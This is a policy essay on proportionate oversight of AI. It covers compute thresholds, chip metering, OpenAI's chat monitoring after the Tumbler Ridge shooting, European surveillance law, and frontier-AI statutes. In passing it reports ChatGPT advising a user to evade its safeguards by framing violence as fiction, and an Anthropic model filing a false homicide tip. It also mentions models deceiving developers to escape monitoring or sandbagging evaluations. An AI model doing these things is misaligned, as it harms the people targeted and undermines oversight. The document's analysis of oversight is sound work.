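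Confidential computing hides what a customer computes, which is a real drawback for oversight, but the provider still knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, and can switch them off. A government could let providers suspend very large jobs when customers refuse to identify themselves or answer reasonable questions, and could give those customers a prompt hearing. This would stop some dangerous runs without making everyone else's data readable.

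### What a threshold costs

All of these measures are less burdensome if they apply only to very large training runs. The cost of renting chips gives a rough idea of whom a threshold would affect.

Suppose a chip performs 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, and costs roughly $139 million. Only a few companies could afford it. A run of 10^23 FLOP would cost about $139,000 and take 100 chips about 29 days, which many universities and small firms could afford.

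The compute threshold needed to catch a given capability falls over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate continued and rental prices stayed the same, matching the performance of today's 10^26-operation training run would cost about one-sixth as much after a year.

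| Years from now | FLOP needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $139 million |
| 1 | 1.7×10^25 | $23 million |
| 2 | 2.8×10^24 | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 4.6×10^23 | $643,000 |

Nobody knows whether progress will continue at this rate, and the gains may differ between kinds of model. But even a much slower rate would create the same problem. If the threshold stays at 10^26, it gradually misses models as capable as those it was meant to catch, and the measure becomes less suitable. Lowering the threshold to keep up with efficiency brings in thousands of harmless projects, which makes the burden harder to justify.

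A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute already misses some of the best models. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the company's 2026 models had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He also said that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders evidently cannot estimate this number well, which is a reason to ask developers or providers for it.

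The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Ansari cites researchers who want to raise it to 10^26 because the compute used for the largest models has grown so quickly. The change would spare companies whose models are no longer exceptional. Someone worried about a fixed danger, such as help with building a biological weapon, would want to lower the threshold instead, because the danger remains when more people can afford a model that poses it.

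A legislature should therefore decide what the compute threshold is for. The threshold can stay high and rise with the industry if the aim is to track the few largest projects. But within a few years compute becomes a poor guide to which models have a particular dangerous ability, so testing models directly is likely to work better if the aim is to catch all of them. The threshold needs regular review in either case.

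### Counting inside the chip

Engineers have proposed building the monitoring into the hardware, so that a regulator could learn how much computing took place without seeing the work. Exposure notification similarly limited what health officials learned, but its users had little reason to tamper with their phones, while a chip's owner might have a strong reason to tamper with the chip.

Ansari compares three designs for an on-chip meter:

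- The first spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. They deduct each calculation from an allowance and can stop the chip when it runs out. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100.
- The second puts one separate processor in a tamper-proof case, where it checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Nobody has shown how much this would slow the chip down.
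- The third adapts counters that the H100 already contains. It would be the cheapest, but the counters exist for debugging, and software can reach them, so a determined owner could probably falsify the results.

Only the third could be ready soon, and it suits owners who are willing to cooperate. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop fully, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. A court could not treat a device that does not yet exist as an equally effective alternative, but it could ask whether the government was paying to develop one. The Israeli government largely failed to do this for alternatives to phone tracking.

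Confidential computing makes monitoring harder, but it could also help. The protected part of a chip can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it is running. A customer could run an approved measuring program alongside the training and send a regulator the result, such as whether the run stayed below the threshold, without revealing the model or its data.

| Method | What it can show | What it fails to verify |
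|---|---|---|
| Location signal | The chip is in an allowed area | Who uses it, and for what |
| On-chip meter | How many operations the chip performed | Whether they belong to one large run, and whether the model is dangerous |
| Attestation | Which program ran in the protected hardware | What the customer does on other machines |

Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. A regulator could combine readings from many chips to detect a training run split among them, though it would need to know which chips worked together. Metering chips cannot show whether a model is dangerous, because the same number of operations can train a weather model or one that helps hackers.

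For customers who rent chips, a meter adds little privacy because billing records already give a similar count without exposing anyone's data. Its main advantage is that it also works in privately owned data centres, where no cloud company keeps such records. But using meters there extends monitoring to people who have never shared their usage with anyone. If a chip can also stop when its allowance runs out, whoever issues the allowance has far more power than a reporting rule would give them. A law that requires meters should therefore specify whether they may only count usage or may also switch a chip off, as some proposals to halt AI development would require.

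## Monitoring what people ask AI models

To learn what people do with a finished model, a company has to examine their conversations, which is much more intrusive than counting chips and operations. OpenAI already does this and reports some users to the police. It did not report Jesse Van Rootselaar, and much of the current debate is about whether it should have been required to.

### What OpenAI saw in June 2025

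On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company closed the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", so it did not contact the police. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence over several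 days, and that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police before management decided against it.

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found her second account only after her name became public.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months ago". A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider a report, and under the new criteria it would have reported the June 2025 account. OpenAI did not tell Global News when the change took effect. If it was before the shooting, the company could have reviewed the accounts it had recently banned. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked for a review of this kind in March, covering every message the company had flagged in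 the past year.

The published rule is still vague. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) commits the company to notifying police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI now says it would report an account like Van Rootselaar's, but she attacked eight months after the company flagged her, which is not imminent in any ordinary sense. OpenAI is probably right to read "imminent" loosely, but users cannot tell from the rule which conversations could get them reported to the police. A law this vague might fail the legal-basis step.

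### The lawsuits and the chat logs

The victims' families filed seven lawsuits in California in April, and another thirty followed in September. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province and the local school board also sued on 21 September.

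The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. It claims in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, notes that no court has tested these allegations. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the other claims and wants British Columbia's courts to hear them, because the case involves local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The company might also use these issues to contest the claim about the telephone call, since a warning prevents an attack only if the police can act on it effectively.

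The province's main claim rests on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied this duty to an AI company. Another obstacle is that in 1980 the California court refused to extend the duty to a county that had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. The judges thought a warning to the whole public would do little good. The province may reply that it wanted OpenAI to call the police rather than warn the public.

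The province's attorney general has also asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Her stated aim is "a pathway to human accountability for AI's actions", which is broader than a duty to report users.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents. The company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

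OpenAI also tried to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed in the California cases. On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release on 8 December, except for material about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, which bars companies from disclosing users' electronic communications, but had failed to show that it covers ChatGPT. Corley did not decide that chats fall outside the Act, but if other judges do, chatbot users will have less legal protection than people who send email.

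### 120 attackers among 1.2 billion users

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Nobody knows how many of them are planning an attack in a given week, but suppose the number is 120. Suppose also that a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which would be excellent for such a difficult task.

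- Planners flagged: 120 × 0.99 ≈ 119
- Innocent users flagged: 1,199,999,880 × 0.001 ≈ 1,200,000
- Share of flags that are right: 119 ÷ 1,200,119, or roughly one in 10,000

So few flags are right because innocent users outnumber planners by ten million to one. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in ten million. Even with 1,200 planners, only one flag in 1,000 would be right. Israel's phone tracking was right far more often, and the people it flagged received a text message rather than a visit from the police.

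Human review improves the figures considerably. Suppose a reviewer escalates 90% of the real planners and clears 99% of the innocent users, and a second reviewer does equally well with the remaining cases. The company could also raise the classifier's threshold. The table assumes that the stricter setting catches half the planners and wrongly flags one innocent user in a million.

| System | Planners found (of 120) | Innocent users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
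|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 119 | 1,200,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| With one human review | 107 | 12,000 | 1 in 113 |
| With two human reviews | 96 | 120 | 44% |
| Stricter classifier alone | 60 | 1,200 | 1 in 21 |
| Stricter classifier with one human review | 54 | 12 | 82% |

At ten minutes a case, the first human review of 1.2 million flags would take 200,000 hours every week, the full-time work of 5,000 people. They would spend nearly all of that time reading the private conversations of users who had done nothing wrong. The stricter setting spares almost everyone from review but misses more than half of the planners.

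The table is also too optimistic, because it assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. If the software mistakes a novelist's murder plot for a real plan, a reviewer may too. The opposite mistake, taking a real plan for fiction, is just as likely. Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting shooting scenarios as fiction. In Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez says that current models cannot reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm.

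OpenAI's numbers are much smaller than those in the example. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that the company made over 200 referrals from July to September, or about 15 a week. OpenAI says these referrals help disrupt violent plots. It has not said how many users it flagged, how many referrals led to an arrest or how the total compares with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including any of those figures.

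It is hard to judge whether an individual report to the police was right. After a tip from OpenAI, Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag, and he denies guilt. His lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. This is a serious objection, because a threat can read very differently if the chatbot prompted it. In August, Anthropic reported a man to the San Francisco police over messages that appeared to threaten its chief executive. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and the police neither detained nor charged him.

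More scanning would probably not have made a difference in Tumbler Ridge. The classifier found the account, and employees were worried enough to debate it. The failures came afterwards, in the decision not to report her and in the second account. A lower threshold for reporting would have helped, but the harm it would do depends on how many other users OpenAI banned for similar conversations and how many of them went on to hurt anyone. OpenAI knows at least the number of bans and should publish it, along with how many of those users it would report under the new rule.

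### European rulings on mass surveillance

European courts have spent more than a decade deciding when governments may collect everyone's communications data. Most of the cases concern phone and internet records, which show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the European Court of Justice struck down an EU directive that made companies keep such records for between six months and two years. The judges accepted that the records could help solve serious crimes, so the directive was suitable. It failed the necessity test because it covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to crime. It also set no objective limits on police access and did not require a court or independent body to approve it beforehand.

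La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, then brought two cases that produced more detailed rules. In 2020 the court allowed general retention of traffic and location data only to meet a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The second case, in 2024, concerned a French agency that warns people suspected of illegally sharing films and music. The court made it easier to keep IP addresses, provided that companies store them strictly apart from other data so that nobody can build a picture of a user's private life.

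| Data kept on everyone | Permitted purpose | How long | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location | Serious threat to national security | As long as strictly necessary, renewable if the threat continues | A court or independent body must be able to review the order, and its decision is binding |
| IP addresses | Fighting crime, if stored separately | As long as strictly necessary | Required before officials link the data in ways that could reveal someone's private life |
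| Names of account holders | Fighting crime | No set limit | Not generally required in advance |

The court has never fixed a maximum number of days, but it has refused to let governments widen the meaning of national security. In a 2022 case that arose from an Irish murder conviction, it held that even very serious crime falls outside that meaning. To fight serious crime, governments can order companies to keep the data of particular groups or places, chosen on objective grounds, or to preserve a suspect's existing records.

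The 2020 ruling also covered automated analysis, which is closer to what AI companies do. A government may have software search everyone's traffic and location data only while a serious threat to national security lasts, again subject to independent review. The search criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person must re-examine each match before officials take any action against someone. This re-examination is clearly necessary when 9,999 out of every 10,000 matches are wrong.

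The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, has been more permissive in one respect. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), it held that intelligence agencies may intercept foreign communications in bulk, including their content, if there are safeguards at every stage. An independent body must authorise the interception at the outset, and the state must provide supervision during it and independent review afterwards. The court reasoned that the intrusion grows as officials move from collecting messages to searching them and then reading them. Britain's system failed because a minister issued the warrants, the applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and analysts needed no prior internal approval to search for a named person.

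### Applying the rulings to chat logs

These rulings apply to chatbots partly by analogy. They limit what governments do or order, while OpenAI scans conversations voluntarily and, in Europe, has to follow ordinary data protection law. Several also interpret a directive on electronic communications, which may not cover a conversation with a chatbot.

A government order that AI companies keep every conversation in case the police need it would almost certainly fail. Chat logs are content, and none of the EU court's exceptions for general retention covers content. In a 2015 case about Facebook data, the court held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, so no benefit could justify it. The human rights court reached a similar conclusion in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), about a law that required messaging services to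 store everyone's messages for up to six months.

A narrower order could be upheld, such as one requiring a company to keep account names and IP addresses, or to preserve the conversations of a user whom its reviewers had already identified as dangerous. A government that wanted companies to scan all chats would need stronger reasons than the court demanded for traffic data, because the software would examine what people wrote. Under the approach in *Big Brother Watch*, an independent body would also have to approve the categories the software looks for, which AI companies now choose themselves.

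Companies' own retention also matters, because stored conversations can be used for other purposes. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York told OpenAI to preserve even the chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in newspapers' copyright lawsuits. The company would normally have erased them within 30 days, and the obligation lasted until September. Government requests to OpenAI for the content of users' accounts have also increased, from 13 in the second half of 2024 to 75 in the second half of 2025. The company disclosed data in response to 62 of those 75. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 requests for the first half of 2026.

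Those are tiny numbers for a service with more than a billion users, and a request about one suspect is much easier to justify than scanning everyone. But the elevenfold rise in 18 months suggests police have begun to treat chatbots as a routine source of evidence. Short retention periods limit that use but don't prevent it, since police can still ask a company to preserve a suspect's chats. A company could delete most conversations after a few weeks and keep flagged ones only until its reviewers have decided what to do and the user has had time to appeal.

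### Measures short of a police report

Many dangerous requests can be dealt with before anyone reads a conversation.

| Measure | Who learns something new about the user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | Nobody | Users can disguise what they want |
| Send it to a weaker model | Nobody | Honest experts get worse answers |
| Analyse totals across many users | Nobody, if the groups are large | Cannot identify a dangerous person |
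| Check identity for dangerous capabilities | The company | Excludes honest users who cannot or will not prove who they are |
| Have staff review flagged chats | A few employees | Exposes many innocent conversations |
| Report the user to police | The state | A mistake can do serious harm |

Refusing to answer is the measure most like closing a contaminated well, because it removes the source of the danger without confining anyone. It works best when the answer itself is dangerous, such as instructions for making a pathogen. When the company is unsure of a user's intent, switching them to a weaker model is a useful alternative, since an innocent user still gets some help. Neither measure does much to stop someone who has already decided to attack people with an ordinary gun and knows how to use it.

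A company needs only totals for some purposes. It can count how often people ask about a weapon, or how often its model's refusals fail, without linking the results to names. These counts would show whether a new danger is growing and whether a safeguard works.

Identity checks are easiest to justify for a few dangerous capabilities. Barez gives the example of a graduate student who studies pathogens to reduce their risks. If the student can prove where they work, the company can answer questions that it refuses from anonymous users, and has less reason to treat the conversation as suspicious. Requiring identification from all 1.2 billion users would fail the necessity test, since most only want help with everyday tasks such as writing an email or finding a recipe. The check should also be separate from the chat log, so that the company can confirm that someone is a qualified biologist without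 attaching a name to everything they ask. Norway's second tracing app similarly separated proof of a test result from the patient's identity.

Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that checking people who use models is harder than checking companies that train them, because software automatically generates very large numbers of requests. One person can also spread requests over many accounts, and anyone who runs a model on their own computer avoids the provider's monitoring entirely. Heavier monitoring gives dangerous users more reason to switch to running models themselves, while ordinary users stay and are monitored. This weakens the argument that monitoring meets the suitability test, but does not defeat it, because some people planning violence do use the large commercial services.

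OpenAI is adding steps between a refusal and a ban. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that the company may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. The company can also notify a parent in rare cases if a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress. The response can then depend on what a particular person has done, as with New York's tuberculosis patients.

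Banning a user withdraws the service from someone who may be dangerous, but it also stops the company from seeing what that person asks and the chatbot from directing them to help. In June 2025 OpenAI considered Van Rootselaar dangerous enough to ban, but nobody outside the company knew of its concern. Reviewers who ban someone because they fear real violence, but do not contact the police, should have to record why.

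### The duty to warn and its costs

US law already requires companies to report images of child sexual abuse that they find, and OpenAI sent 126,597 reports under that duty in the first half of 2026. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further, requiring companies that host users' content to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Neither law requires companies to search for such material, and the EU law also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service under the EU law.

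In February, Canada's justice minister threatened legislation unless OpenAI quickly changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged ministers to cover chatbots in a revised bill on harmful online content.

The case for a duty to warn is strong once an employee has read a conversation and believes that the user intends to kill someone. The worst intrusion on privacy has already happened, and a warning adds a burden on one person, about whom there is specific evidence. Perhaps nobody else knows of the danger. It is also hard to see why a company should be free to weigh a possible massacre against its reputation or workload when therapists do not have that choice.

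But monitoring may also stop people from asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot what they would never tell another person, and a reply that calms them or sends them to a doctor could prevent an attack. They are less likely to write anything if they expect the police to read it. OpenAI accepted part of this argument in 2025. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that the company did not automatically refer suicidal users to the police, out of respect for their privacy.

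Some evidence supports this worry. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared US states that introduced a duty to warn for therapists at different times, and estimated that mandatory duties increased homicides by 5%, perhaps because patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is a single study, and other differences between the states could explain part of the result. Chatbots also differ from therapists, so the finding may not apply to them. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a duty to warn can cause more deaths than it prevents, which would make it fail on suitability regardless of its effect on privacy.

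Many Canadians already distrust organisations with their personal information. British Columbia's privacy commissioner cited a survey in which three-quarters of Canadians were less willing to share such information with organisations than five years earlier, and about half had deleted an account over privacy concerns (Harvey, 2026, *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit*). The survey was not about chatbots, so it does not measure how many people would stop confiding in one.

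A duty to search every conversation is much harder to defend than a duty to report what staff have already found. It would force small companies to build surveillance systems, and in the United States it could turn a private company's scanning into a government search. Jenin Younes, a civil liberties lawyer quoted in the Al Jazeera article, takes the danger of mass-casualty attacks seriously but thinks that forcing companies to create such a system is probably "a bridge too far".

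The better law would therefore apply only when a trained reviewer concludes that a user poses a credible threat to someone else's life, whether or not the user has named a date. It would exclude suicidal users who threaten nobody else, and require companies to send the chatbot's replies with the user's messages. It would also require a person to approve each report. Al Jazeera reported in October that an Anthropic model had submitted a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police.

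The penalties need as much care as the duty. If a company faces enormous damages for each attacker it misses and no penalty for each innocent person it reports, it will report almost everyone its reviewers are unsure about. In the example above, 12,000 innocent users and 107 planners were still flagged after one human review. Police could not investigate that many people every week, and the real threats would be hard to find among the false ones. A court that extends *Tarasoff* to OpenAI would create liability for missed attackers only. A legislature could instead protect a company that follows a reasonable procedure and records its decision, and penalise one that ignores its own reviewers without giving a reason.

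## Registration, inspection and audit of AI developers

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws regulating the companies that build the most capable AI models. These laws bind a few large businesses, so they raise fewer privacy problems than scanning users' conversations. They differ mainly in who checks the companies' claims. California and New York give officials no power to inspect a developer, Illinois relies on private auditors, and the EU can test a model itself.

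### Three state laws and the EU's AI Act

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the first of the state laws and has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as nearly identical in their definitions and requirements. Most of their duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year.

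Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it looks for catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send officials a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

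The EU's AI Act covers more models, because its threshold is 10^25. Developers of models above it must evaluate them for systemic risks, report serious incidents and give the European Commission technical documentation when it asks. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026), it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. The Act also lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code and appoint outside experts to do the testing.

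| Law | What developers disclose | Who may inspect | Maximum penalty | Expiry or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, risk summaries, critical incidents within 15 days | No inspection power | $1 million per violation | No expiry; yearly advice on definitions from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, but incidents within 72 hours, plus owners and contacts | No inspection power | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No expiry; yearly report from 2028 may recommend changes |
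| Illinois SB 315 | Framework, risk summaries, critical incidents within 72 hours | Private auditors, yearly from 2028 | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for repeat violations | No apparent expiry date |
| EU AI Act | Documentation on request, serious incidents | The Commission or its experts | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No expiry; Commission review by August 2029, then every four years |

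New York also requires large developers to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the portal opened on 10 November. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, renew its statement every two years and pay a share of the oversight office's costs. After a hearing, an unregistered company can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

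These burdens are light. The leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as both legislatures acknowledged, and they are allowed to redact trade secrets. The fines are also light. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.002% for a company with $50 billion in revenue, which could owe $1.5 billion under the EU's rule. New York originally capped its fines at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

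The benefits are less certain, partly because of how the laws define a critical safety incident. In California and New York, the theft of a model or a loss of control over one counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could therefore have no duty to report the theft of a dangerous model until somebody is hurt, though an early-warning system should cover the theft itself. The main exception to the injury requirement is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

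The compute threshold is another weakness. Some of Anthropic's best 2026 models fall below it, so the company could release them without the reports these laws require. California's Department of Technology must advise by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether the definitions still cover the most advanced models. It must also consider whether outsiders can verify which models are covered.

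None of the laws requires anyone to check whether the reports have prevented any harm. Permanent duties are reasonable when the burden is this small, but a review should at least look for such results. In the EU, the Commission's power to change the compute threshold lasts five years, but it renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. In Lauenroth's ideal, a power would instead end if the legislature did nothing.

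New York's law also lets its oversight office add reporting requirements. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the governor suggested the state could require an AI "kill switch". The office would probably need a new statute for that, since the current one is about disclosure.

New York's office may pass confidential reports to other government bodies at its discretion, and neither state limits what the recipients may use them for. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing the reports between states through an existing platform for financial regulators. That makes sense for safety, but the states should first bar recipients from using the reports for any other purpose.

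### Auditors and whistleblowers

A company that reports on itself can describe its own conduct too favourably. Illinois tries to solve this problem by requiring a developer to retain an independent third party to audit its compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

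An audit can detect false statements without giving the state a copy of everything the auditor sees. But because the developer hires the auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the developer happy. And an audit of compliance with the developer's own framework may provide little evidence about whether that framework is any good.

California relies more on employees. A developer may not punish staff who assess or manage serious risks if they tell the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

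Whistleblower protection is much less intrusive than having inspectors read staff messages, but it is not equally effective, because it fails if nobody inside the company notices the danger or dares to report it. Whistleblower protection and audits work better together, and Allen and Selgelid thought a strict rule of least infringement would wrongly exclude this kind of combination.

### Choosing a proportionate test

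The EU requires developers to evaluate their models but does not specify how much testing the Commission may demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply the three main steps of proportionality to that question in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but they write in a personal capacity.

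They interpret suitability as informational value, meaning how much an evaluation reveals about the risk it is supposed to assess. An evaluation must reach some minimum level, which depends on four qualities:

- It is realistic if it reflects the conditions of actual use, such as incomplete information.
- It is sensitive if it can detect meaningful changes in ability. A test that every model passes, or every model fails, reveals little.
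- It is specific if it measures abilities that matter for the particular risk.
- It is rigorous if its results are valid and reliable.

An evaluation fails the necessity test if another is at least as effective and less burdensome. The burden includes both the resources needed to develop and run the evaluation and its intrusiveness, such as access to sensitive parts of the model or interruptions to the service. The evaluations that pass this test form a Pareto frontier, along which more information always means a greater burden.

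Some invented scores show how this works. Suppose the minimum effectiveness is 3.

| Evaluation | Effectiveness | Burden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | Unsuitable |
| B | 4 | 2 | On the frontier |
| C | 4 | 5 | Unnecessary, because B is as good and cheaper |
| D | 7 | 6 | On the frontier |
| E | 9 | 15 | On the frontier |

Balancing means choosing between B, D and E. Mougan and colleagues would base the choice on the model's likely risk, the confidence in that estimate, the size of the company and how far the company created its own constraints. On that last factor, a developer that leaves two days for testing before a launch would have little ground to object that a two-week test is too slow.

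Their example concerns an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three ways of testing for this ability:

- HonestCyberEval shows the model sections of code that contain planted flaws. It is cheap, and failure is informative because the task is so simplified, but success is only a weak sign of danger.
- BountyBench is closer to how security professionals work and covers more stages of an attack. It requires testers to set up several connected systems.
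- CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws, so its results are statistically stronger. It also appears to be the most expensive.

Registration, inspection and audit each have versions that achieve something less intrusive methods cannot, so the necessity step does not eliminate any of the three.

Mougan and colleagues therefore suggest testing in tiers. A regulator would start with the least demanding test and stop if the model clearly failed. If the model passed, if the result was ambiguous, or if other signs pointed to danger, the regulator would require a more demanding test, and continue until it was confident enough in its estimate of the risk. New York City's tuberculosis orders escalated in a similar way.

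The tiered method's main advantage is that it spares weak models from expensive testing. But a capable model might fail because the testers used it badly or because it deliberately concealed what it could do, and testing would then stop too early. Regulators could guard against this by giving harder tests to a random sample of the models that fail.

Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has determined how informative an evaluation must be, or found a reliable way to decide when two evaluations are equally effective. Researchers also need to find ways to make tests less burdensome without losing information. Even with that research, the final choice would require what Mougan and colleagues call a "scientifically grounded normative judgment".

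The second gap matters most for proportionality. A regulator can nearly always claim that no less burdensome test is equivalent, because its preferred test will be better in some respect, such as realism or rigor. EU courts also give regulators discretion over complex technical questions. The Commission should therefore have to publish which less burdensome tests it rejected and why. The method also counts mainly the burdens on the company, so it would need an extra step for a test that exposed users' conversations or researchers' private messages.

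### When inspectors need a warrant

An American law that let officials inspect AI developers would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes. The basic rule comes from *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). Camara repeatedly refused to let a San Francisco health department inspector into his home for a routine housing inspection because the inspector had no warrant. The Supreme Court agreed that the city needed one but made it easy to get. Inspectors do not have to suspect a violation in a particular building, as long as they choose buildings by reasonable standards, such as their age or the time since the last inspection. The Court applied the same principle to business premises that day.

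The US Supreme Court allows warrantless inspections in closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court held that owners in such industries expect less privacy, and upheld the inspection because it met three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest, inspections without a warrant must be necessary, and the statute must limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant.

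In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court declined to extend this exception to hotels. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The majority found this unconstitutional because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied. It said the Court had treated only four industries as closely regulated: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. It distinguished hotels from these partly because running one poses no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

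AI developers have a short regulatory history, but the argument about risk is stronger for them than for hotels. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court had also warned against relying on history alone, because that would rule out warrantless inspections of new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power. A court might accept that reasoning for frontier AI. Legislators would be unwise to depend on it, though, because letting companies seek review before they comply would hinder oversight very little. Officials could order a company to preserve its test results and security logs while a judge considered its objections. A rule that scheduled routine visits to every large developer in rotation would probably satisfy *Camara*.

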